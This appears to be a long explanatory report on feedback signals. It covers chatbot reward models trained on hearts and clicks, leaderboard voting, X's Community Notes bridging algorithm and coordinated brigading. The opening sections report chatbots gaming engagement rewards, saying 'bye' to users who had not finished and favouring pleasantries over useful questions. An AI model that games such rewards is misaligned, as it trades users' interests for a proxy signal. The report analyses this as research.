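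Two versions of a chatbot were trained to earn heart reactions, and the more aggressive one said goodbye more often. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The share of answers with "bye" rose from 0.72% in the baseline to 2.8% in the aggressive version, which sometimes said it repeatedly to users who hadn't finished. Per 100,000 answers, that is about 2,080 extra goodbyes for 28 extra hearts. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

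The same reward model predicted hearts well for chatbots that Meta had not trained to earn them. Across ten such earlier versions, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often live users gave hearts. A signal can therefore be a good measure of models not trained on it but a poor target for training. Hearts were also associated with users returning in their second week, but that doesn't show that earning more hearts by these methods would bring people back.

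### Why Meta stopped training directly on clicks

Meta's most detailed account of the problem comes from a different product, the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of the underlying model and name four distortions in users' reactions:

- Clicks come late. Users often skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and click on the final answer instead. A reward model trained on these clicks favours verbose answers over useful questions.
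- Clicks cluster at friendly endings. Users tend to click when a conversation closes with thanks and good wishes, so the reward model learns to value pleasantries. Nie and colleagues compare this to the GPT-4o episode.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions varies by task. It differs between romantic role-play and image generation, for example, so a reward model can predict clicks by recognising the task, without judging the answer.
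- Mood carries over. The reward model pays too much attention to how satisfied the user already seemed in earlier turns and too little to the latest answer.

Better volunteers or more clicks wouldn't fix these problems. Even if every user reacted honestly, a heart at the end of a pleasant chat would be a reaction to the whole chat, but the training data would attach it to the last message.

A failed release made Meta more cautious. The reward model rated version 12 above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, an unusually high rate, but in only 43.7% on internal traffic. In the live test, one measure of engagement was flat and the other fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had led the model to produce kinds of answer that the reward model couldn't score reliably. They now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

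Meta therefore uses preferences from trained annotators as its main reward. It uses predictions of whether a user will click thumbs-up or keep chatting only as extra scores when ranking candidate answers for training examples. This limits how strongly training optimizes for clicks, because the language model no longer learns by repeatedly testing what raises the click signal. But the overall goal is still engagement, and a chatbot can be engaging without being good for its users.

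Correcting the reward model isn't always enough. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues deleted all emojis from answers before the reward model scored them, so emojis couldn't affect the score. The average number per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The researchers attribute this to the language model copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, and they now clean up the training prompts too.

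### Complaints in the conversation itself

Liu and colleagues studied the feedback users write in their messages, rather than their clicks, and found that its meaning depends heavily on where it comes from. The prompts that led to praise were of higher quality than average in WildChat, a set of conversations from a free chatbot service, but of lower quality in conversations from Chatbot Arena, where many came from users who praised a model to encourage it to carry out harmful tasks.

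Liu and colleagues also count a lot of ordinary conversation as feedback. For example, they include a request to label a chart's axis, because it implies that the first chart was incomplete. By this definition, 85 of the 86 WildChat messages they labelled from the fifth turn onward contained feedback. When they asked GPT-4o mini to label these fully annotated conversations, it found only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 61% of the messages it picked out contained feedback.

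Even a correctly identified complaint may be a poor guide to what most people asking the same question want, because it reflects what one user wanted. The researchers had a stronger model write one new answer using the complaint and another from the original request alone. A reward model preferred the first answer 48% of the time when it was shown the complaint, but only 19% of the time when it wasn't.

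### Votes and behaviour in late 2026

Leaderboard operators have published more about their current use of feedback than AI companies have. In July 2026, Arena added an optional ranking that combines votes with checks of factual accuracy. In its post announcing the ranking, Arena acknowledged that votes may not always reflect whether claims are correct, because checking them is slow. The default ranking doesn't include these checks.

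Later that month, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the company introduced scores from reward models trained on millions of its users' votes. Arena can use these scores to rank a new model before people vote on it. The scores could also favor long, cheerful answers, as voters do, unless Arena removes that preference during training.

For AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, Arena has partly replaced votes with behavioural signals. Since June it has counted events such as file downloads, retries and expressions of disapproval. These signals don't require anyone to press a button, but they can also be distorted. One score measured whether an agent fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so agents that made more mistakes had more chances to gain credit, while an agent that got everything right gained none. Arena changed the formula in September.

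## How does Community Notes look for agreement between opposed groups, and what does that cost?

Chatbot Arena's style correction estimates how much an answer's length contributed to its votes and subtracts it. Community Notes makes a similar correction for political viewpoint. Its bridging algorithm estimates how much of a note's approval comes from raters who tend to like that kind of note, and scores the note on the rest.

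An early version of the pilot had no such correction. It recommended a note if at least 84% of the note's ratings were "helpful", so a large enough group of like-minded raters could get a note approved on its own. Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter described the replacement in 2022.

### How the score is calculated

The algorithm treats a "helpful" rating as 1, "not helpful" as 0 and "somewhat helpful" as 0.5. It then looks for a set of numbers that reproduces the ratings as closely as possible through this formula:

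r̂_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here r̂_un is the predicted rating of note n by user u, and the other terms are:

- μ, the general leniency of all raters;
- i_u, the extra leniency of this rater;
- i_n, the note's helpfulness once the other terms have explained what they can;
- f_u and f_n, the leanings of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the two lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways.

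The algorithm infers raters' leanings from their ratings, without being given labels such as liberal or conservative. If two groups keep rating the same notes in opposite ways, the best fit puts the groups at opposite ends of the scale.

To find the numbers, the algorithm minimises this total over all the ratings:

Σ [(r_un − r̂_un)² + 0.15(i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + 0.03(f_u² + f_n²)]

The first part is the squared gap between each real rating and its prediction. The rest is a penalty on large values, known as regularisation, which limits how much a few ratings can sway the estimates. The penalty is five times as heavy on leniency and helpfulness as on leanings. The algorithm therefore attributes ratings to viewpoint where it can, and a note's helpfulness score mainly reflects approval that viewpoint doesn't explain.

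A note counts as helpful if i_n is at least 0.40, and as not helpful if i_n is −0.08 or lower. A note in between needs more ratings. X's basic rule now also requires a helpful note to have only a small leaning, with |f_n| below 0.5. X keeps changing the details, and the live system has more parts than this.

### Why 80% approval can beat 90%

Suppose that μ is 0.17, that no rater is unusually lenient or strict, and that raters on the two sides have leanings of +0.8 and −0.8. Leave out the penalties for now. Nine raters on the first side find Note A helpful, and one rater on the other side doesn't. A perfect fit has to satisfy two equations:

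0.17 + i + 0.8f = 1

0.17 + i − 0.8f = 0

Adding them gives i = 0.33, and subtracting them gives f = 0.63. Note B has an average rating of 0.8 on both sides, so its leaning is zero and its helpfulness is 0.8 − 0.17 = 0.63.

| | Note A | Note B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall approval | 90% | 80% |
| Helpfulness (i) | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Leaning (f) | 0.63 | 0 |
| Does X show it? | No | Yes |

Note A would get the same score if 900 people on the first side approved it, because more approval from one side doesn't show whether the other side approves.

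With the penalties restored and the raters' numbers held fixed, the helpfulness scores fall to 0.27 and 0.55, but the outcome is the same. The penalties matter more when only one side has rated a note. Suppose ten raters at +0.8 all find a note helpful and nobody else rates it. We can't tell from the ratings alone whether the note is good or partisan, since any combination in which i + 0.8f = 0.83 fits them perfectly. With the real penalties, i = 0.19 and f = 0.76, so the note stays hidden. If both penalties were 0.03, i would be 0.50 and f would be 0.40, and X would publish the note even though only one side had rated it. Much of the bridging therefore comes from the choice of which explanation to penalise more.

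Under this rule, a note can pass without majority approval from both sides. In this simplified calculation, if equal numbers from each side rate a note and everyone on one side approves, the note passes once about 26% of the other side's raters approve. The other side can therefore block the note if roughly three quarters of its raters reject it.

### Which raters count

Wojcik and colleagues ran the calculation twice. After the first run, they dropped raters whose judgements had matched the provisional outcomes less than 66% of the time, along with people who had written too many poor notes. These filters removed about half the raters and half the ratings in the pilot data.

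A rule like this could encourage people to vote with the crowd, as the *League of Legends* Tribunal did. The designers reduced the problem by judging raters only on ratings made before a note had a status to copy. But a rater who is good at guessing what others will think still does better than an equally careful one who isn't. New contributors face the same incentive, because they can write notes only after enough of their ratings have matched the final outcomes.

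Community Notes gives careful and careless raters about the same influence if they pass its filters. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out that the model gives all raters equal influence once it has accounted for ideology. They propose a version that also accounts for rater quality.

### Does the hidden scale match real politics?

The algorithm could split raters by something unrelated to politics, such as a taste for long notes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) checked this in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, using all 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings up to March 2025. They recomputed the leanings that the algorithm assigns and compared them with the politics of the accounts that the notes were about.

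In the United States the match is close. About 95% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress leaned one way, and about 95% of those on Democratic members' posts leaned the other. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also estimated the politics of ordinary accounts in 13 countries from the politicians they followed. These estimates predicted which way a note leaned with an average score of 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In Japan and Brazil the scale reflected attitudes to elites as well as left-right politics.

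The algorithm seems to find each country's main political divide, but it finds only one. Wojcik and colleagues found that adding a second scale barely improved predictions on the pilot data, but a single scale can still miss some disagreements. If a religious minority has members on both sides of the main divide and objects to a note, the algorithm can't represent that objection separately and may treat the note as broadly accepted.

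### What published notes achieve

Published notes are usually accurate where researchers have checked them. In a 2024 letter in the medical journal *JAMA*, Matthew Allen and colleagues judged 97.5% of a sample of 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be entirely accurate. Good sources on vaccines are easy to find, so notes about elections or wars may be less accurate.

Readers also trust notes more than plain warning labels, according to research reviewed in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026). This may be partly because a note explains what is wrong with a post, while a label only marks it as false. A professional fact-checker could also write an explanation, so not all of this advantage comes from the voting rule.

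The best evidence for the voting rule comes from two surveys of Twitter users by Wojcik and colleagues. They showed people misleading posts, with or without a note, and asked whether they agreed with each post's main claim. In the first survey, notes made people 22% less likely to agree when chosen by the old 84% rule and 41% less likely when chosen by the bridging algorithm. Readers also found the bridging notes more helpful, by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans.

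The 41% is probably too high, because the researchers had used that survey to pick the best of several algorithms, and the top result in such a comparison tends to be partly luck. In the second survey, with new notes, the reduction was 26%. But that survey also included notes that scored too low to be published, which may have lowered the figure. The researchers found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans in how much the notes changed their agreement.

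The result also depended on what the researchers asked readers. When they asked whether a post was accurate, the notes had no significant effect. The researchers suspect that some readers accept that a claim is wrong but still call the post "accurate" because they think it points to a larger truth.

### Why a strong effect on readers can be a weak effect overall

Twitter also tested notes on live users by withholding them from some. People who saw a post with its note were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the post than people who saw it without the note. This reduction applies only to people who see the note, and most people who see a misleading post see it before it has one.

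Mohammadi and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which reposts fell by nearly half after a note appeared. But notes took 15 hours on average to appear, and by then a post had typically reached 80% of its audience. Halving the remaining 20% would reduce the post's total spread by only about 10%. Another 2024 study, led by Yuwei Chuai, found no significant overall reduction in engagement with misleading posts as X expanded the programme.

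A larger and newer estimate, published in *Nature Communications*, falls in between. It covers 237,180 posts and their reposts between October 2022 and June 2024. According to the summary in EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026), displaying a note reduced later spread by 61.2% on average, while total engagement across the system fell by 14.9%. If both figures describe the same posts, about a quarter of the spread was still to come when a typical note appeared. Notes had less effect on political posts and on posts by prominent accounts.

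Notes may also lead people to take posts down. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 33.4% of posts with a published note had disappeared by the time they collected their data, compared with 15.1% of posts whose notes had not been published. The two groups of posts differ in other ways, so the notes may not have caused the whole gap. Mohammadi and colleagues cite two studies that found less welcome side effects. In one, replies became angrier after a note appeared, and in the other, users with small followings often gained followers after receiving a note.

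### Most notes stay hidden

Between January 2021 and January 2025, contributors wrote 1.6 million notes on about a million posts. Mohammadi and colleagues found that 8.3% of the notes reached helpful status and 87.7% remained in "Needs More Ratings". Raters clearly rejected the remaining 4% or so. Of the posts with a proposed note, 13.55% received one that reached helpful status.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti give a higher publication rate, 11.97%, partly because they counted only notes that call a post misleading. They excluded notes arguing that a post needs no correction, which X never shows to the public.

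Estimates of the delay differ too. Mohammadi and colleagues report an average of 26 hours for notes that were eventually published. For early 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report a median delay of 4 hours 47 minutes from the note's submission and 15 hours 17 minutes from the original post. These figures can both be right, because a minority of very slow notes raises the average without moving the median much. Judging by these medians, much of the delay comes before anyone submits the successful note, so a faster voting rule couldn't remove that part.

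Delays are worse when a lot happens at once. *The trust consensus paradox*, by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches disinformation, examined a sample of widely shared false claims about two hurricanes in 2024. Only 10% had a visible note, and those notes took 46 hours on average to appear. Ordinary replies are much faster. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a study of 2.2 million posts in which 99.3% of the misleading ones had a reply debunking them within two hours. Replies can appear immediately because nobody has to agree with them first, but that also gives readers little reason to trust one reply over another.

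Writing more notes on a post doesn't always produce one that reaches helpful status. The post with the most notes in Mohammadi and colleagues' data is Donald Trump's mugshot, posted in August 2023 with the caption "Election Interference". Contributors wrote 90 notes on it, and none had reached helpful status when the researchers published their findings.

### Why elections get fewer notes

If the algorithm withholds notes that divide the two sides, it should publish notes on divisive subjects less often. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested this by comparing notes about four elections with all notes from the same weeks.

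| Election | Election notes published | All notes published |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

The publication rate for election notes was less than half the general rate in the United States and about a quarter lower elsewhere. It was 39% for notes about scams, frauds and impersonation, which no political party defends. Rates were also low for some political accounts. About 3% of Elon Musk's posts with proposed notes got a published note, as did less than 0.1% of those from Kamala Harris's campaign account.

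Bouchaud and Ramaciotti call this under-moderation "by design". The "by design" part is hard to dispute, since it follows from the formula. The figures are weaker evidence of how many good notes the rule suppresses, because the researchers didn't check whether the unpublished notes were accurate. People may also write worse notes during an election, including notes that argue with an opinion instead of correcting a fact.

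The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that has often criticised X, found that accurate notes weren't displayed on 209 of 283 misleading posts (74%) about the 2024 US election, as Fortune (2024) reported. So at least some of the missing notes were good, though the group chose the posts and judged the notes itself.

### The ballots in Los Angeles

The clearest example comes from the Los Angeles mayoral primary on 2 June 2026. Posts on X claimed that a late update had added 24,000 votes, none of them for Spencer Pratt, the prominent conservative candidate. DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, traces the rumour to an automated Associated Press feed. The feed loaded new totals for one group of candidates and, a minute later, for the group that included Pratt. Somebody took a screenshot in between. Across the two updates,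 Pratt gained 21,870 votes, more than either of his main rivals.

County records showed this, and the US Attorney in Los Angeles, who serves in Trump's Justice Department, publicly called the claim false. DiResta found 60 notes on 29 posts that repeated it, with about 25 million views between them. Fifty-one debunked the rumour, while eight argued it was true. X published none of the 60.

A separate analysis tool classed nearly all of these notes as deadlocked rather than short of ratings. DiResta concludes that when one side wants to believe a claim, that side can veto a basic fact-check by disagreeing with it.

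That reading is probably right, but her data cover the notes and their status, not who voted which way. The posts may instead have circulated mostly among people on one side, leaving too few raters from the other. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that competing notes on heavily annotated posts split the ratings between them, but with only about two notes per post, splitting can't have mattered much here. Someone could test the veto directly by checking X's published ratings to see whether raters on one side had rejected the accurate notes by something like the three-to-one margin that the simplified calculation requires.

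### What NewsGuard counted

In October 2026, NewsGuard found that 93.1% of the X posts it had identified as making false midterm claims had no note. The percentage is of posts, not separate claims. According to The Straits Times, NewsGuard had identified "dozens" of posts, 13 of which had notes. The newspaper gave no sample size, but if those 13 posts were the remaining 6.9%, the total was about 188.

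IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) also counts by claim, and says that posts spreading 23 of the 27 falsehoods went unflagged. If so, the 13 notes covered about four claims. Musk posted at least four of the false claims, and none of those posts had a note.

NewsGuard chose which posts to include, so 93.1% isn't an estimate for all false election posts on X. It also counted before the election, and some notes may have appeared later. The larger problem is that a post may lack a note because nobody wrote one, because too few people rated it, or because the two sides disagreed. Only the last is a direct drawback of bridging. Often nobody has written a note. X users had requested notes on 1.91 million posts by March 2025, and contributors had proposed one for only 12.5% of them, according to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti. The Los Angeles case involves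 fewer posts but is better evidence about the algorithm, because contributors had written accurate notes and other people had rated them.

### Is withholding notes the price of trust?

The people who built Community Notes knew about this drawback. Wojcik and colleagues warned in 2022 that the system might recognise good notes only on trivial topics, although they said it was also producing good notes on contentious ones. In *The Making of Community Notes*, an interview with the team, the engineer Jay Baxter defends showing no note when raters can't agree. He argues that if a note hasn't won over people who usually disagree, "there's a limit to its usefulness", because it probably wouldn't change many readers' minds.

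Baxter has also argued that the algorithm makes use of partisanship. People who dislike a note's conclusion will check its sources thoroughly before rating it helpful, so the notes that pass tend to be accurate and neutral in tone.

Withholding drafts also keeps bad notes from appearing under posts. In October 2025, a proposed note wrongly stated that an MSNBC video of a crowd in Boston was from 2017. X never approved the note, but the *Columbia Journalism Review* reported that screenshots of the draft spread and that Senator Ted Cruz posted, then deleted, a tweet based on it. With a looser rule, the note might have appeared under the video with X's apparent endorsement.

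The argument about persuasion is weaker than it looks. Baxter says that even on polarising subjects, notes often succeed when they concern something objective, such as a video of an old bombing presented as new. But the Los Angeles count was just as objective, and the notes on it still failed. A note can also be useful without persuading committed partisans, since many readers of a viral post have no firm view yet, and raters aren't a sample of those readers.

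ISD suggests that publishing more notes on controversial subjects might erode trust. This is plausible, and the larger gain among Republicans in the first Twitter survey fits it. But none of these studies lowered the threshold and measured whether trust fell, so nobody knows how much trust depends on the present threshold. X could test this by showing a random group of users notes that scored, say, 0.3 or more.

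Citing professional fact-checkers may also help more notes reach helpful status without changing the threshold. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that US notes with such citations reach it 21.3% of the time, well above average, and that the rate is 26.9% when right-leaning contributors write them. Fact-checkers may choose claims that are easier to settle, so the citations may not explain the whole difference. Still, contributors seem to agree more easily when a professional has already done the research, which is a reason to keep both fact-checkers and notes. Meta has instead replaced its US fact-checkers with notes, and in September 2026 it began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries as a step toward doing the same there. Its Oversight Board, which Meta funds but doesn't control, said that notes were not an adequate replacement.

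### When agreement is evidence of truth

The algorithm measures whether opposed groups accept a note and doesn't check the note's facts. Acceptance is a sign of accuracy only if raters on the side less sympathetic to the note respond to evidence.

Suppose the sympathetic side approves 90% of accurate notes and 60% of inaccurate ones. Its approval alone is weak evidence, because accurate notes are only 1.5 times as likely to get it. Now suppose the opposed side, in the role of Baxter's sceptical rater, approves 40% of accurate notes and 5% of inaccurate ones, and that the two sides judge independently. Both sides then approve 36% of accurate notes and 3% of inaccurate ones, so accurate notes are 12 times as likely to get joint approval.

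On a more heated subject, the opposed side might approve only 2% of accurate notes and 1% of inaccurate ones. An accurate note would then be only three times as likely as an inaccurate one to win approval from both sides, and more than 98% of accurate notes would stay hidden. Readers could learn almost nothing from a note's absence, because nearly all notes would be hidden, accurate or not.

Opposed groups can also share a mistake. If people on the left and right hold the same misconception about nutrition, a note repeating it could pass easily, while a correct note might fail with both groups. The algorithm removes only the bias that divides raters, so shared biases remain, such as a preference for confident writing. Raters can also manipulate the algorithm, and simulations suggest that a small share of bad raters can keep good notes from being published.

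For some questions, designers should measure acceptance. No public record can settle whether a summary of the abortion debate is fair, so approval from both sides is about the best evidence available. Researchers have begun to apply bridging to AI preference data, which contain many such questions alongside ordinary questions of fact. When a record exists, raters' agreement is a poor substitute for checking it. In Los Angeles, for example, anyone could look up how many votes Pratt had received.

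## How few coordinated users can change an outcome on a platform?

The raters who failed to agree about the Los Angeles ballots may all have given their honest opinions. In brigading, a group coordinates its flags or votes to get a particular outcome. How many people this takes depends largely on how the platform turns those flags or votes into a decision.

When a platform simply counts votes, the number of coordinated users needed to change the outcome depends only on the margin. Suppose 1,000 people vote on a post, 520 for it and 480 against. A group of 41 new voters can defeat it by all voting against, which makes the count 521 to 520. If the group can instead persuade people who voted for the post to switch, it needs only 21 of them. The same numbers would be enough if a million honest people had voted and the margin were still 40.

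Bigger crowds usually produce bigger margins, but on divisive items the margin grows more slowly than the crowd. When opinion is evenly split and people vote independently, the gap between the two totals is typically about the square root of the number of voters, or about 32 votes among 1,000 people and 1,000 votes among a million. Reversing the result therefore takes a group about 3% of the size of the smaller crowd, but only 0.1% of the size of the larger one. If opinion is instead split 52 to 48, a million voters produce a margin of about 40,000, which is much harder to overcome.

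### When a few flags are enough

One flag can be enough to start a review. On a site such as YouTube, the number of flags isn't supposed to affect the decision, but it can if reviewers make mistakes. Suppose each flag on an acceptable post gets its own review, and each review has an independent 2% chance of wrongly removing the post. Fifty flags then raise the chance of removal to 64%. If the platform merges them into a single review, the chance stays at 2%.

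Platforms disclose little about how they process flags, so outsiders usually can't tell which of these is closer to the truth. Zhang and colleagues cite a case study of Weibo, the Chinese social network, where fans publicly organised to report posts critical of their favourite celebrities.

For *The weaponization of platform governance*, Meisner (2023) conducted in-depth interviews with social media creators who had experienced mass reporting, which Meisner describes as targeted, automated flagging meant to get content removed and accounts banned. The creators had few sources of help afterwards.

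Interviews are good evidence that creators suffer from these attacks, but we can learn little from them about how many flags an attack needs. Flags are anonymous, so a creator who loses an account usually can't tell whether five people reported it or 500, or whether the platform would have acted after one report. Only the platform's records could show how often mass reporting succeeds.

### A simulated attack on Community Notes

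A bridging algorithm should be harder for coordinated users to manipulate than a simple vote count, because extra votes from one side add little. Truong and colleagues tested this with simulated data, because on the real platform nobody knows for certain which notes deserve publication or which raters are honest.

The simulation had 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, with about 1.84 million ratings distributed among them much as on X. Each note had a true helpfulness score and a political bias, and each rater had a bias and a degree of leniency. These values, plus some randomness, determined how raters voted. X's open-source code then selected notes to publish using only the votes. A note deserved publication if its true helpfulness was above 0.4 and its bias was small.

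The algorithm made mistakes even when every rater was honest. It withheld roughly 40% of the helpful notes in the mildest realistic scenario and more than 80% when raters differed greatly in leniency. Sparse ratings seem to cause many of these errors. When 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes in a smaller test, the algorithm missed only 1.3% of the helpful ones.

Truong and colleagues then added "bad raters", who judged unhelpful notes honestly but marked down helpful ones. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, every note the algorithm published was unhelpful. When bad raters marked down helpful notes only about 70% of the time, the same result took just over 20% of all raters. The bad raters didn't need to communicate. The 12% figure is approximate because the researchers ran only one simulation for each combination of the number of bad raters and their behaviour.

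A second kind of bad rater marked down helpful notes only if they leaned a particular way. These raters began to affect the targeted notes when they made up about 5% of the crowd. At about 20%, practically all the helpful notes on the targeted side disappeared, while notes on the other side were unaffected. It probably took more of these raters than of the first kind because each one marked down only about half as many notes.

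Polarisation and raters' tendency to choose notes from one side both made the attack easier. Depending on how these two factors combined, between 5% and 19% of raters were enough to suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

The study found that every published note was "unhelpful", meaning that it fell short of the study's standard, not that it was false. With the study's settings, notes that deserve publication have an average true score of about 0.75. When 25% of raters attacked one side, the targeted notes that were still published scored 55% lower, or about 0.34, which is not far below the 0.4 threshold. The attack did more damage by cutting the share of targeted notes published from about 20% to about 1%.

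### Why the filter stops working

A large enough group of bad raters can change the standard meant to filter them out. The filter drops raters who match fewer than about two thirds of the algorithm's provisional decisions, but those decisions come from the raters' own votes.

Suppose a bad rater rates ten notes, six unhelpful and four helpful, and marks all ten "not helpful". If the provisional decisions are right, the rater matches 60% of them and the filter removes the rater. If bad raters manage to change the decision on just one of the helpful notes to "not helpful", the match rises to 70% and the rater stays. If they change all four, the bad rater matches every decision, and the filter instead removes an honest rater of the same notes, who matches only 60%.

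In the simulations, the filter caught nearly all the indiscriminate bad raters but stopped working once they reached about 12% of the crowd. It did worse against one-sided attacks, where most of the people it removed were honest even when it caught many of the attackers.

However, the results were much the same when Truong and colleagues turned the filter off. The filter's failure left the system unprotected, but most of the damage must have come directly from the way the bad votes changed the notes' scores.

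### How realistic is the attack?

The simulated attackers can recognise a helpful note, which real people can't always do. But a real attacker who wants to protect one party could simply reject every note that criticises it. The filter might even rate this attacker as more reliable, because many of those notes would deserve rejection.

The study also assumes that bias has only one dimension, as the algorithm does. Truong and colleagues consider this the most basic test the algorithm should pass, since real raters also differ in ways such as age, race and social class. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) warn in *Gaming Consensus* that giving the algorithm more dimensions might lead it to look for agreement between people who differ over writing style or humour instead of politics.

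Even small percentages of raters can be many people. Truong and colleagues modelled their data on a record of about 1.15 million raters, so 5% is 58,000 people and 20% is 231,000. An attack would need fewer people if they were unusually active. On the real platform, the busiest 20% of raters give about four times the average number of ratings. If the share of ratings is what matters, an attack would need only a quarter as many people that active, but reaching 5% would still take more than 14,000.

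### Five votes against one note

Most brigades presumably want to hide or promote particular notes, which takes far fewer people than disabling the whole system. Suppose ten raters on each side judge a note, and all ten on one side and three on the other find it helpful. Under the simplified scoring calculation used earlier, the note scores 0.42, just above the 0.40 it needs.

If five more people from the less sympathetic side rate the note "not helpful", its score falls to 0.37 and X stops showing it. Had 100 people on each side voted in the same proportions, those five extra votes would have left the score at 0.41, and the note would have stayed up. A note that has few ratings and only just passes is therefore easy to remove, even with a bridging algorithm.

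Selvam and colleagues, a team from Stanford and X, studied the opposite attack, in which a group tries to get a weak note published. Using real ratings but only the core formula, they estimated that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could push up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the threshold, if the accounts appeared to hold different views. None of the notes that the formula had already scored as not helpful could be pushed over it with so few ratings.

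The live system is harder to fool than this estimate suggests. X looks for people whose ratings match suspiciously often, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side. Following the study, it also compares a note's score with one based only on raters it has asked to take part. A weak note that gets published will also attract more raters, who may vote it back down.

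X may have better protection against groups that promote notes than against groups that hide them. According to Social Media Today, X announced that when it finds abnormal correlations in ratings, it "automatically prevents those ratings from contributing to notes achieving helpful ...". As worded, this wouldn't stop a group from voting down a good note. But Selvam and colleagues state that X can also drop suspicious ratings entirely, which could help against both kinds of attack.

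### Five accounts in the UK election

In the best-documented political case, Indicator found five accounts, about as many as in the calculation above, that appeared to be working together during the 2024 UK election to remove notes from Conservative Party tweets. It linked them to a higher-than-usual loss of visible notes on 84 tweets by Rishi Sunak, then the prime minister, and other Conservative accounts.

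The five accounts rated 97% of the corrective notes on these tweets unhelpful. They also regularly wrote their own notes arguing that no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words. Two of the accounts were active almost only during the election. Indicator doesn't know who ran the accounts, and says that they didn't always succeed and that their arguments weren't always wrong.

Some of those notes would have disappeared anyway, as about 30% of displayed notes do. Chuai and colleagues found that the odds of a note disappearing were about 18% higher if the post was political and 22% higher if it came from a verified account, but about 16% lower if its author leaned right rather than left. Applying all three differences to the average gives an expected rate of roughly 35% for notes like those on the Conservative tweets. Only losses well above that rate would suggest something unusual.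 A stronger test would be to delete the five accounts' ratings, rerun X's code and see which notes come back.

### The pro-Harris volunteers

The 2024 US case became public through *‘Block Community Notes We Don’t Like’*, an article in The Federalist, a conservative outlet. A pseudonymous X user wrote it after joining a Harris campaign server on Discord, a group-chat service. Team Harris Walz's *Discord*, the campaign's guide for volunteers, confirms that the campaign ran such a server and called it a "Virtual Field Office".

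A more detached account, The Daily Dot's *Harris-Walz Discord locked down after user leaks chats*, describes one of the published messages, in which a member asks volunteers to downvote a proposed note on a clip from the campaign's X account. The clip showed Donald Trump calling political opponents the "enemy within", and the note said the campaign had taken him out of context. The Federalist attributes the request to a Democratic National Committee employee and says the server also offered training in how to gain the right to write notes. When The Daily Dot published its story, the campaign had closed the server to new members but had not commented.

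These messages are good evidence that somebody tried to organise votes, but they don't show how many volunteers voted or whether their votes changed anything. The Daily Dot infers that enough people downvoted the proposed note on the clip because no note appeared, but about nine in ten proposed notes never appear. The Federalist itself calls the volunteers' efforts on Community Notes "largely ineffective" and reports that one member complained about the algorithm's protection against bias.

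The volunteers may also have believed the note was wrong. According to The Daily Dot, the note's supporters relied on a remark Trump had made at a different event.

### One standard for every case

In a third case, described in CJR's *Get Noted* (2025), a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers made an unsupported claim on X that Jacqueline Kennedy used methamphetamine. A note correcting the claim reached helpful status in about three hours. The channel then publicly asked its subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost its status. CJR found at least 20 similar requests by this channel and one other.

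A convincing case of successful brigading needs evidence of coordination, of the votes themselves and of their effect. None of the three cases has strong evidence for all of them:

| Case | Evidence of coordination | Evidence of votes | Evidence of effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conservative tweets, UK, 2024 | Indirect: same targets and sometimes identical text | Strong: 97% of corrective notes marked down | Moderate: more notes vanished than usual |
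| Pro-Harris volunteers, US, 2024 | Direct: a written request | None published | None published |
| Telegram channel, 2025 | Direct: public requests | None published | Weak: one note vanished after a request |

The UK case is the strongest evidence that a small group changed what people saw, although no published message shows the accounts agreeing on a plan. In the US case, there is strong evidence that a group tried to do this but no evidence that it succeeded. The evidence from the Telegram case falls between the two, because the timing suggests that a campaign made notes disappear, but many notes disappear without one.

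Researchers could check the last two cases more closely because X publishes the ratings. A sudden burst of "not helpful" ratings soon after a request, especially from people who rarely rated similar notes, would be much better evidence than a note's disappearance.

### A brigade or people who agree?

Votes alone are rarely enough to tell a coordinated group from people who sincerely agree. Five Conservatives who thought the notes on their party's tweets were unfair might each reject nearly all of them without having spoken to each other. The one-sided attackers in Truong and colleagues' simulation don't exchange messages either. They all follow the same rule, and honest partisans who disliked every good note against their side would produce much the same data. In Los Angeles, accurate notes stayed hidden, although DiResta describes no organised campaign against them.

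Which tweets people target can reveal more about coordination than how they vote. Suppose five people each rate notes on one in ten of a party's annotated tweets, chosen independently. The chance that all five rate notes on any particular tweet is one in 100,000, so a long list of shared targets would strongly suggest coordination. But people with similar politics see many of the same posts. X also sends contributors notifications and shows them a feed of notes that need ratings, which could lead strangers to the same notes. Identical wording is harder to explain by shared exposure, so it is among the best evidence of coordination in the UK case.

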